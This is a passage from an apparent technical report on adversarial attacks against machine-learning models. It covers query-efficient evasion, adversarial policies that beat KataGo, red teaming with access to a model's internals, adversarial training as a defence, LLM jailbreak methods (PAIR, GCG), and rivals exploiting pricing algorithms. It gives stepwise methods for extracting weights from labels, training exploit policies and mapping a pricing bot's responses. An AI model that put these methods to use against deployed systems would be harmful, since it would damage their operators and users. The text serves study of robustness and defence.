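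Some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. For example, a service that bans people for uploading forbidden images reacts only when its classifier flags one. Label-only attacks trigger many flags because they work near the classifier's decision boundary, where about half of all small changes to an image produce one that is flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes a version of HopSkipJump that makes fewer of these "bad" queries but needs about 10 million queries in total for every 1,000 bad ones. Such an attack could escape a system that counts only flagged inputs, but the number of queries would stand out if the system counted all of them.

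A pricing system may create a similar imbalance. Asking for a quote is usually free, while a rival that tests the system by changing its own price risks losing sales or margin each time. Counting quote requests would not detect that rival, because it only needs to watch the posted price.

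## Why more information makes attacks cheaper

In the experiments described so far, attackers who knew less usually needed more queries. This is partly because attackers can ignore any information they have, so having more can't hurt an attacker who uses it well. This explains the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how many ways the input can change and how much the attacker learns from each answer.

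### An attacker can ignore information

Suppose two attackers face the same target with the same budget. One sees only labels, and the other sees labels and also has the weights. The second attacker can do anything the first can, simply by setting the weights aside. If $S(a)$ is the success rate of strategy $a$, then

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{labels only}} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{labels and weights}} S(a),$$

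because the best choice from a larger set can't be worse than the best choice from a smaller one inside it.

Knowing which model is the target can help an attacker a lot or not at all. Suppose the target is equally likely to be model A or model B, and the attacker has one attempt. If one input fools only A and another fools only B, an attacker who has to guess succeeds half the time, while one who knows the model always succeeds. If a single input fools both, knowing the model adds nothing. Knowing the target therefore helps less when attacks transfer easily between the possible models.

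The inequality compares the best possible attacks, so it isn't contradicted by two earlier results that compare particular ones. In the first, a label-only attack mostly beat one that used the top score. In the second, the Square Attack beat projected gradient descent where the gradients were misleading. An attacker with the weights could have run the Square Attack on their own copy of the model, though they would still have to notice that the gradients were misleading and have time to try something else.

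### One linear model at each level of knowledge

An example with a linear model shows how large the gain can be. The model has 150,528 inputs, one for each value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker can change each input by at most $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031, and wants to raise the score.

With the weights, the attacker moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign. Each input then adds $0.01 \times 8/255 = 0.00031$, and together they raise the score by about 47. Without any knowledge, the attacker can only pick signs at random, which typically moves the score by

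$$0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.12,$$

as often down as up. The two changes are the same size under the maximum norm, but knowing the signs makes the change almost 400 times as effective.

An attacker without the weights can learn them from queries if the model accepts any input. If the model returns exact scores, the equation solving described earlier takes 150,529 queries, one for each weight and one for the bias. If it returns only labels, the attacker can find the weights' relative sizes by varying one input at a time and bisecting to the decision boundary. Twenty halvings per input narrow the boundary point to about a millionth of the starting range.

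The attack doesn't need the sizes, though. It needs only the signs, which are much cheaper to get from labels:

1. Take one input with each label and bisect the line between them, keeping a point just below the boundary. If their scores differ by 10, then 15 halvings bring the score to within 0.00031 of the boundary.
2. Raise one input value by $8/255$ and query the result. If the label changes, that weight is positive. If it stays the same, the weight is negative.
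3. Return to the boundary point and repeat step 2 for the next input value.

| What the attacker has | What they learn first | Queries | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | About 0.12, up or down |
| Exact scores | All the weights | 150,529 | 47 |
| Labels | All the weights, up to a common scale | About 3 million | 47 |
| Labels | Only the signs | About 150,543 | 47 |
| Weights | Nothing more | 0 | 47 |

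Hiding the scores multiplies the number of queries needed to copy this model by 20 but adds only about 14 queries to an attack. The difference would be larger if the weights varied in size, because finding the sign of a very small weight requires a point closer to the boundary. However, small weights contribute least to the attack, so the attacker could skip them.

The attacker may not need every sign either. If the original image's score is 5 below the boundary, about 16,000 known signs are enough to push it across. A firm that judges its risk by how hard its model is to copy could therefore badly misjudge how easily an attacker can manipulate it.

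Researchers have quickly extracted exact copies of simple models from real services. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a logistic regression on Amazon's service to recognise digits, then extracted a copy in 70 seconds with 650 queries. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Copying neural networks and logistic regressions with several classes took up to 100 times as many queries when they used only the predicted labels.

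### A gradient covers every direction at once

In the linear model, an attacker who knows the weights can compute the effect of all 150,528 inputs in one pass, while an attacker who sees only scores has to compare two of them to learn the effect of one change. Comparing scores for a random pattern of changes tells the attacker whether to use that pattern or its opposite, but almost nothing about other patterns.

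Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out what this costs in convex problems, where a point that is lowest among its neighbours is also lowest overall. They compare a method that receives a gradient at each step with one that receives two function values, which here would be two scores. After $k$ steps with $d$ inputs, the remaining errors are of the order of

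$$\frac{RG}{\sqrt{k}} \;\text{ with gradients} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{RG\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{k}} \;\text{ with pairs of values.}$$

Here $R$ measures the size of the region to search and $G$ limits how steep the function can be. To reach the same error, the attacker without gradients needs $d$ times as many steps. Duchi and colleagues prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, no method restricted to such pairs can avoid this slowdown in general. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, find that random searches usually need at most $d$ times as many steps as gradient methods.

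The proof of the lower bound uses linear functions with unknown signs, like the example above, but with noisy observations. Every wrong sign adds a fixed amount to the error, so the attacker can't get close to the best answer without learning most of the signs.

Sending several pairs of queries at each step saves time but doesn't reduce the total number of queries. With about $d$ pairs per step, the attacker needs roughly as many steps as someone with gradients, but still about $d$ times as many queries in total.

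Duchi and colleagues also point out that the two methods would take the same amount of work if each entry of the gradient took as much work to compute as one function value. But Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, an earlier version of the work with Spokoiny, notes that computing the whole gradient takes at most four times as much work as computing the function. Someone with the weights of the linear model can therefore compute all 150,528 entries of the gradient with about as much work as four function values.

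The measured slowdown on images is much smaller than $d$. The network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked has 268,203 inputs, but their attack took a median of 11,550 queries with full scores, about 290 times the 40 steps of a typical attack with the weights. The Square Attack needed even fewer queries for the easier goal of causing any wrong answer. One reason is that the lower bound applies to the hardest problems of its kind and to attackers who want nearly the best possible result, but someone fooling a classifier only has to cross a boundary and can also use what they know about images. A network's loss isn't convex, so the theorems also don't guarantee that an attacker will succeed with $d$ times as many steps.

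For pricing, the assumption that both values in a pair come from the same conditions may matter more. Two quotes requested seconds apart probably meet it, but a rival who changes its own price once a week gets each response under different demand and costs. When only one noisy value is available under each set of conditions, the number of steps needed for the hardest convex problems grows with $d^2$. With 20 inputs, the penalty could be around 400 instead of 20, although the difference generally disappears when the function is linear. Customers who can request quotes freely may therefore learn about a pricing system much faster than a competitor who watches it.

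### How much each answer reveals

Another way to measure the attacker's task is to count the possible targets they must tell apart. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale measured in queries. They count the queries an attacker needs to do at least half as well as one with full knowledge. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training data. If the attacker also knew the data, and training involved no randomness, they could rebuild the model and would need no queries.

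After $q$ yes-or-no answers, an attacker can have seen at most $2^q$ different sequences, and so can choose among at most $2^q$ different attacks. If each attack works on at most a fraction $s$ of the models the target might be, the chance of success is at most $2^q s$. An attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time therefore needs

$$q \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{0.99}{s}.$$

If each attack works on one possible model in 1,000, the attacker needs at least 10 queries. If one attack works on 99% of the possible models, this lower bound drops to zero. This quantifies the earlier point about transfer, that an attacker doesn't need to identify the target when the same attack works on nearly every candidate.

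Głuch and Urbanke compare two ways of learning to separate points on two parallel lines. Attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, takes a number of queries at least proportional to the size of its training set, because answers about one region reveal little about the others. For a classifier with a straight boundary, two bisections are enough, regardless of the amount of training data. If this carries over to pricing, learning a single formula for every product would take far fewer queries than learning prices set from separate data in each local market.

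However, the guarantees can be very weak. Another of their results is that more accurate models require more queries, provided the errors fall in unpredictable places. For a model with a 0.1% error rate that an attacker with full knowledge could fool on half of all inputs, the formula gives a minimum of only eight queries in the most favourable case. Real attacks usually need far more than this minimum.

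Some answers reveal more than a yes or no. Mutual information, $I$, measures in bits how much one answer reduces uncertainty about something hidden, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, argue that an attacker who accepts a probability of error $p$ needs at least

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2(1/p)}{I}$$

queries. Doubling the information in each answer would therefore halve the minimum.

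The formula works as a rule of proportion for weak, noisy hints, but its exact values can be wrong. A noiseless answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit and settles the question in one query, yet the formula gives nearly seven queries for a 1% error. The proportion holds up better with noisy answers. If each answer is right 60% of the time, it carries 0.029 bits, and a majority vote needs about 130 answers to reduce the error to 1%. At 70%, each answer carries 0.119 bits, about four times as much, and the vote needs only about 30.

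Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven language models released in 2024 and 2025, showing the attacker different parts of the output.

| What the attacker sees | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 1,000 |
| The answer and the scores of its tokens | 100 |
| The answer and the model's full written reasoning | A few dozen |

For attackers who adjusted each query based on earlier answers, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information in each answer. On logarithmic scales, the fitted slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97, where −1 means exact inverse proportion. For attackers who didn't adjust their queries, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, and seeing the scores made no difference because these attackers never used them. A trained network estimated the information per answer, and the attacks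 stopped at 2,000 queries, so the proportional relationship is probably more reliable than the query counts.

The same check works for the linear model. The signs of its weights form one of $2^{150{,}528}$ combinations, and each label carries at most one bit. If every combination is equally likely, finding all the signs with a 1% chance of error takes at least 149,022 label queries, according to a corrected form of the bound that Kaneko and Baldwin also give. Testing one sign at a time is therefore close to the best possible method. In real image models, neighbouring weights are often related, so there is less to learn.

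A similar count shows that a seller gains little by rounding its prices. A customer can learn at most 6.6 bits of information from a quote that can take 100 values. Rounding to 10 values only halves that limit, to 3.3 bits. A customer who learns only whether a discount applies gets at most one bit.

### What information cannot do

Knowing more about a model makes its weaknesses easier to find but doesn't create them. If an image's score in the linear model is 50 below the boundary, the attack fails even if the attacker knows the weights, because the best permitted change adds only 47. If the score is 0.05 below the boundary, about one in three random changes is enough, so knowing the weights helps little. Knowing them makes the difference between failure and success only for images between these extremes.

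Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, observe that theoretical work has mostly studied whether adversarial examples exist, not how hard they are to find. A firm can try to remove weaknesses or make them harder to find. Restricting information does only the second, and it doesn't protect against a former engineer who already has the weights.

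The argument that attackers can ignore information also depends on the target staying the same whatever they know. A firm that publishes its pricing rule may change the rule because rivals will read it, perhaps by limiting how far one competitor's price can move its own. Rivals would then know more about the rule, but it might be harder to manipulate than the secret one.

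## Opponents trained to beat one particular agent

The targets in the query attacks answered one input at a time. An agent that plays a game, drives a car or resets a price every hour acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it sees next. An attacker can tamper with the agent's observations or enter its environment as an opponent, customer or rival.

### Changing what the agent sees

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the fast gradient sign method against agents that play four Atari games. The agents received the last four screens as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images and gave a weight to each possible move. A game screen has no correct label, so the researchers treated the move with the highest weight as correct and changed the pixels to make the agent less likely to choose it.

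Attackers with the target's weights often cut the agent's score by half or more using an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image can't record a change that small, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers going into the network. Another version of the attack limited the total change across all the inputs. At the same $\varepsilon$, that total could turn about 28 pixel values from black to white. In Pong, this version added a fake ball below the real one.

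Huang and colleagues then tested attackers who knew less about the target. One knew the target's training algorithm, network design and training environment but not its weights, and computed the attack on an agent trained in the same way. Another didn't know the algorithm either, and used an agent trained with a different one. The attacks did the most damage when computed with the target's own weights, less with a substitute trained with the same algorithm, and least with a substitute trained with a different one. But when attackers could change a few pixels by a lot, even the least informed attacker did nearly as well in most games as one with full access.

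The fast gradient sign method damages one decision at a time. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack called PA-AD that instead trains a second policy to choose the perturbation $\delta_t$ at each step $t$. If $r_t$ is the target's reward, this policy solves

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker can accept a step that does no harm now if it leads to a larger loss for the target later. However, it must be able to alter the target's observations, which a rival or an opposing player can rarely do.

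### Training an opponent against a frozen target

An adversarial policy needs only ordinary actions, and a frozen target becomes part of its environment. Gleave and colleagues write this with a rule $T$ that produces the next state from the current state $s$, the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and the target's action $a_\nu$. The attacker folds the target's fixed policy $\pi_\nu$ into the rule:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

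Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then search for a good policy. Training goes as follows:

1. Freeze the target's weights, and give the attacker a new network with random weights.
2. Play complete games against the target, recording what the attacker saw and did.
3. At the end of each game, give the attacker a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie.
4. Adjust the attacker's weights so that actions that led to better results than expected become more likely.
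5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Suppose the frozen target plays rock, paper, scissors and chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game for the attacker, rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. The attacker learns to play paper every time. Always playing paper is the best reply to this target but a poor strategy in general, since anyone who notices it can win every game with scissors.

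Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million used to train the targets. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. It was this quick because the attacker could play against the target in a simulator. A rival that could act only once an hour would need more than 2,000 years to take 20 million steps, so an attacker that can't play against the target in a simulator needs a copy of it or a far more efficient method.

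### Blinding the target to its opponent

Gleave and colleagues wanted to know how the adversarial blocker in the finish-line game could win while lying on the ground, so they fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position. The runner then no longer saw what the blocker did.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 47% | 78% |
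| Adversarial | 86% | About 1% |

The runner needs to see a normal blocker, but it wins almost every game against the adversarial blocker when it can't see it. The adversarial blocker must therefore have been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain those wins, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of their games against the normal runner.

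The runner had not learned in training to make good use of what it saw when its opponent behaved like this. A pricing algorithm could have the same weakness if it has learned to respond to competitors' prices only within their normal range.

The attack was weaker where the rules restricted the attacker more. In simulated sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normally trained opponents did. It did even worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer of the values the target observes, 15 instead of 24. That fits the linear argument about many small changes, but a four-legged body is also harder to knock over, so the comparison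 is inconclusive.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not very good at their games, and a stronger agent might not have had such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Players measure search in visits, each of which adds one position. The researchers estimated that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

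The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read its outputs, but it couldn't see the weights. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access, although it is closest to score access on the six levels used here. When a Go program searches for a move, it normally uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which makes sense if the opponent chooses moves the same way. The attacker used KataGo's network for these predictions instead, so it planned against the replies KataGo was likely to make.

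An attacker can win far more often if it predicts its target's replies more accurately. An early version of the attacker, trained against KataGo playing without search, won 15% of games against KataGo with eight visits when it predicted replies from the network alone, and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. Simulating the search multiplies the computation by the number of visits the target uses, and a later, stronger attacker gained nothing from it against KataGo with up to 128 visits.

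The early attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained another attacker against KataGo with the new rule, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation.

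The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, much as a player who always chooses paper loses to anyone who chooses scissors.

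The trained attacker transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it often mispredicted the other programs' moves.

The idea behind the attack transferred much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to capture the ring without a computer's help. According to the project page *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, then the strongest bot available on a public Go server, and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the method against several more programs. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could learn an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one. Keeping a model private therefore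 protects it less if a public model shares its weaknesses.

### What the target's internal state adds

The KataGo experiments don't show how much access to its network helped, because no attacker was trained without it. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, using a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each, then trained four types of attacker against each target. An attacker gained 1 point for scoring a goal, lost 1 for conceding one, and gained 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch it advanced the ball.

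All four attackers saw the pitch. Three of them also received information from inside the target at every step, before either side's actions took effect.

| Attacker | What it sees inside the target | p-value against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box control | Nothing | |
| Action and value | The probability of each of 19 actions, and the target's estimate of its future reward | 0.00638 |
| Latent | The activations of the network's final layer | 0.00001 |
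| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if the extra information made no difference. All three attackers given extra information learned faster than the control and performed better by the end of training. The two with access to the internal activations did best, performing as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million.

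The action probabilities show the attacker what the target is about to do. One side's gain is roughly the other's loss, so the attacker can reverse the sign of the target's estimate of its future reward instead of learning to judge positions from scratch. The activations contain the target's summary of the whole situation, and the target computes both its actions and its reward estimate from them. This probably explains why the full attacker had no clear advantage over the latent one.

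The tenfold reduction is in the number of practice games, which matters most when the target's owner can limit or charge for them. To calculate the target's internal state during a match, the attacker needs both the weights and what the target is observing. Both football teams see the same pitch, but a rival with a stolen copy of a pricing model might not know the firm's stock levels or customer data, and so couldn't reproduce the model's calculations exactly.

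The gain was smaller in a second experiment by Casper and colleagues, in which attackers tried to make GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produce toxic text. Nine attackers saw the model's activations and nine saw only the text. The first group was ahead after 90,000 steps, but the two groups were about level after 150,000. All 18 attacked by changing the model's activations, which requires inside access, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary users.

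Inside access can also spare the attacker most of the training. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that learned a board game from sequences of moves. One attacker reads the probabilities the model assigns to each possible reply and plays the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. Another uses a probe, a small model that reads the board position from the target's activations, and plays the move that makes this reading least accurate.

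### Why inside access may favour the developer

Casper and colleagues argue that attacks like theirs give defenders an advantage. A developer always has the model's weights and activations, while an attacker usually has neither, so a method that needs them helps the developer find weaknesses before anyone else does. Casper and colleagues also conclude that outside auditors may miss serious faults if the developer only lets them send queries.

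The argument is sound about finding weaknesses, provided the developer keeps the internals private. It fails for a published model, and a former employee or supplier may have the same access as the developer. The KataGo results weaken it further, because an attacker can look for weaknesses in a similar public model.

The developer must also be able to repair the flaws it finds. Casper and colleagues trained a simulated running robot against an informed attacker and found no clear gain in robustness over training against an uninformed one. They tested only one simple environment, but the result leaves the claim that the developer can repair these flaws without support.

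### Defences against a trained opponent

Most attempts to repair a vulnerable agent use adversarial training. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. The runner also lost its ability to play a normal opponent, unless the training included normal games. New adversaries trained against the repaired runners won at least as often as the original had, but they had to trip the runner instead of confusing it from a distance.

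In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring of stones. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version using 32 visits. After the attacker trained further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was already in later versions of KataGo, whose developers had kept adding positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that all the affected programs seemed to share. They then trained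 new attackers against each defence, which could query the defended network but not read its weights.

| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from known attacks, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Positions from known attacks, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits |
| Positions from known attacks, May 2024 | Ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
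| Nine rounds of training | Ring, the last attacker in the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training the gift attacker took 6% as much computation as training its target.

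None of the defences withstood the new attackers, but some made attacks considerably harder. The separately trained attacker beat the nine-round target at 512 visits with less than 5% of the target's computation. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time. The last attacker in the series did much better at even higher visit counts, but it had been through every round and used 26% of the target's computation. A defence like this may be enough against an opponent with modest resources but fail against a persistent one.

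Known attacks were easy to defend against, but after the target learned to handle one version of the ring, it lost to a slightly different one, although people find the versions equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a far larger collection of attacks, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A developer's inside access could help most with finding attacks, if the tenfold saving seen in football carried over to Go. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the target while attackers are still learning. The attack would then no longer be a one-player problem, because that depended on the target staying fixed.

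In July 2026, KataGo's developers released the first official version to support transformers, and they describe the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The new architecture is unlikely to remove the weakness by itself, since the vision transformer also lost to the ring attack.

Retraining has also had mixed results outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attack in the strategy game StarCraft II. When the researchers retrained the targeted agents against three fixed adversarial agents on one map, training did not settle on a stable policy and the targeted agents became worse at normal play. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents rewrote attacks and defences for robot software over eight generations. In the walking-robot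 test, the attackers switched to attacking the new defence itself in the fifth and sixth generations. Some repairs worked while other attacks kept getting through, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

Results for language models are more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending model against each other, then tested the defender against other attacks. The success rate of PAIR, which needs only the model's answers, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. That of GCG, which uses the model's gradients, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, so the defender remained more vulnerable to an attacker with the weights. This was an easier test than the one KataGo faced, because the attacks were existing methods rather than attackers newly trained against the finished defence.

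Almost all these experiments concern games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Where interests partly coincide, rewarding an attacker only for the target's failure can produce sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which such an attacker never collected any coins, so every target scored zero, however good it was. The researchers then limited attackers to behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. One of these attackers found a real fault in a target, which relied on the two players always passing each other clockwise. Training against such attackers produced more robust agents. Competing firms are in a similar position, since a rival can hurt a pricing algorithm by selling at a ruinous loss without having found any fault in it. A test of the algorithm should therefore reward the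 simulated rival for its own profit as well as for the algorithm's losses.

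## Rivals that learn and exploit a pricing algorithm

Some pricing algorithms are so simple that a competitor can work them out by watching prices. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices and explained them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has republished. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

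$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 = 1.2684.$$

That is a rise of 26.8% a day, which doubles a price in about three days. At this rate, a copy listed at $134.97 would reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 in about 51 days. The day after the peak, profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon cut its own to $134.97, or 1.27059 times profnath's price.

Eisen and the people he talked to began to think about how to exploit such predictable sellers. Suppose buyers would pay up to $200. That is a guess, but it is close to the $197.67 another seller was asking for a copy, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). If profnath had known bordeebook's rule, it could have charged $200, confident that bordeebook would move to $254 and never undercut it. Someone controlling bordeebook's price could have listed the book at $10, waited for profnath to drop to $9.98 and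 bought profnath's copy. Each plan requires knowing only the ratio the other seller used to set its price, which anyone could have calculated from the two posted prices.

### A repeated price game

Economists study this kind of rivalry with a repeated price game. Two firms sell the same product and set their prices at the same time. Each sees both prices and its own sales, then sets a new price. In each period, firm $i$ earns

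$$r_i = q_i(p_1, p_2)\,(p_i - c_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the quantity it sells at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $c_i$ is its cost per unit. In the simplest version, called Bertrand competition, the cheaper firm makes every sale and firms with equal prices share the sales.

Suppose costs are zero, buyers want one unit in total and both firms charge 0.60. Each earns 0.30, but a firm that cuts its price to 0.56 wins the whole sale and earns 0.56. The other firm has the same incentive, so prices fall until neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. Economists call the resulting price the Nash price, or competitive price, and here it is close to cost. The joint-profit price maximizes the two firms' combined profit, as a monopolist owning both would. If buyers will pay up to 1, the joint-profit price is 1. Another common version uses logit demand, in which sales shift gradually towards the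 cheaper firm. The more expensive firm then keeps some customers, and the competitive price is above cost.

Many simulations of this game use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores its results in a table. For each pair of current prices $s$ and each price $a$ the firm could charge next, the table holds a score, $Q(s,a)$. The score estimates the firm's future profit, with later profit counting for less. After each period, the firm updates one score:

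$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight on the future. In an example with $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the old score is 2.00, the firm earns 0.30 and the best score at the new prices is 2.20. The latest estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 2.20 = 2.39, and the score moves 15% of the way towards it, to 2.06. During training, the firm sometimes charges a random price and otherwise charges the price with the highest score.

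### Mapping the target's responses

In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) tested whether one firm could learn and exploit another's Q-learning algorithm. They took three target algorithms from earlier research and called them TES, KLN and CAL after the researchers who proposed them. Each target trained against a copy of itself and stopped learning after 20,000 periods (TES), 10 million (KLN) or up to 1 million (CAL).

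With 25 price levels between 0 and 1, there are 625 possible pairs of prices. A target that has stopped learning always gives the same reply to the same pair, so its whole strategy is a list of 625 replies. The attacker starts without any of them and proceeds as follows:

1. Charge a price it has not yet tried, and record its own profit and the target's next price.
2. Add the result to a response graph. Each point in the graph is a pair of prices, and arrows lead to the pairs that can follow it. The target's reply fixes one price in the next pair and the attacker chooses the other, so 25 arrows leave each point.
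3. If no untried price is available at the current pair, take the shortest known route to the nearest unexplored one. Stop when no unexplored pair is within reach.
4. Search the graph for the cycle of prices $C$ with the highest average profit, $\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v \in C} r_2(v)$, where $r_2(v)$ is the attacker's profit at the pair $v$.
5. Take the shortest route to that cycle and repeat it indefinitely.

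A cycle can be a single pair of prices that repeats. A cycle that earns 0.7, 0.6 and 0 in turn averages 0.43, so the attacker would do better with a pair that earns 0.5 every time. An efficient algorithm for finding the best cycle needs roughly 10 million operations on a graph of this size, which is trivial for a computer.

### Taking the target's profit, or sharing it

A firm that loses all its profit will probably change its algorithm or switch it off, so Rocher and colleagues also had the attacker look for prices that gave both firms equally high profits. They call this adversarial collusion, because one firm steers the other to high prices without any agreement. The attacker can't see the target's profit, so it assumes that the two firms have the same costs and face symmetrical demand. Under that assumption, the target's profit when it charges 0.6 and the attacker charges 0.8 equals the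 attacker's profit when the prices are reversed.

In the table, the target's profit comes first in the two attack columns.

| Target and demand | Two copies of the target | Attacker maximises its own profit | Adversarial collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TES, cheaper firm makes every sale | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0.000 and 0.600 | 0.300 and 0.300 |
| KLN, same, but buyers drop out as the price rises | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0.000 and 0.243 | 0.091 and 0.091 |
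| CAL, logit demand | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 and 0.363 | 0.255 and 0.255 |

The first attack took all the profit from two of the targets. With KLN's demand, the attacker earned almost 0.25, the most a monopolist could earn. CAL kept some customers because demand shifted gradually, but it earned little more than the roughly 0.22 each firm would earn at the competitive price under the same demand function.

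The evidence for adversarial collusion is weaker. Against KLN and CAL, adversarial collusion raised both firms' profits well above the competitive level, but on average no higher than two copies of the same algorithm had reached. It led to high prices that the algorithm did not reach by itself only against TES. It can be better for buyers than the first attack. In an example with prices between €0 and €25 and KLN's demand, buyers paid €12 when the attacker kept the profit and €6 when the firms shared it. But adversarial collusion could last longer, because the target has less reason to intervene.

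In another example, with prices between €1 and €26, TES kept charging €21 while the attacker charged €16 and made every sale. A trained algorithm may do this because it never learned the value of undercutting at those prices. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning firms can fail to learn this. Suppose every score starts at zero and both firms happen to charge the same high price throughout their experiments. Only that price then has a positive score, so both firms keep charging it.

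Economists call it spurious collusion when prices stay high only because firms' algorithms have failed to learn to compete. In genuine collusion, each firm punishes undercutting by lowering its own price. An attacker can profit by undercutting a firm that has merely failed to learn, but may gain nothing by undercutting one that punishes it severely enough.

### What secrecy cost the attacker

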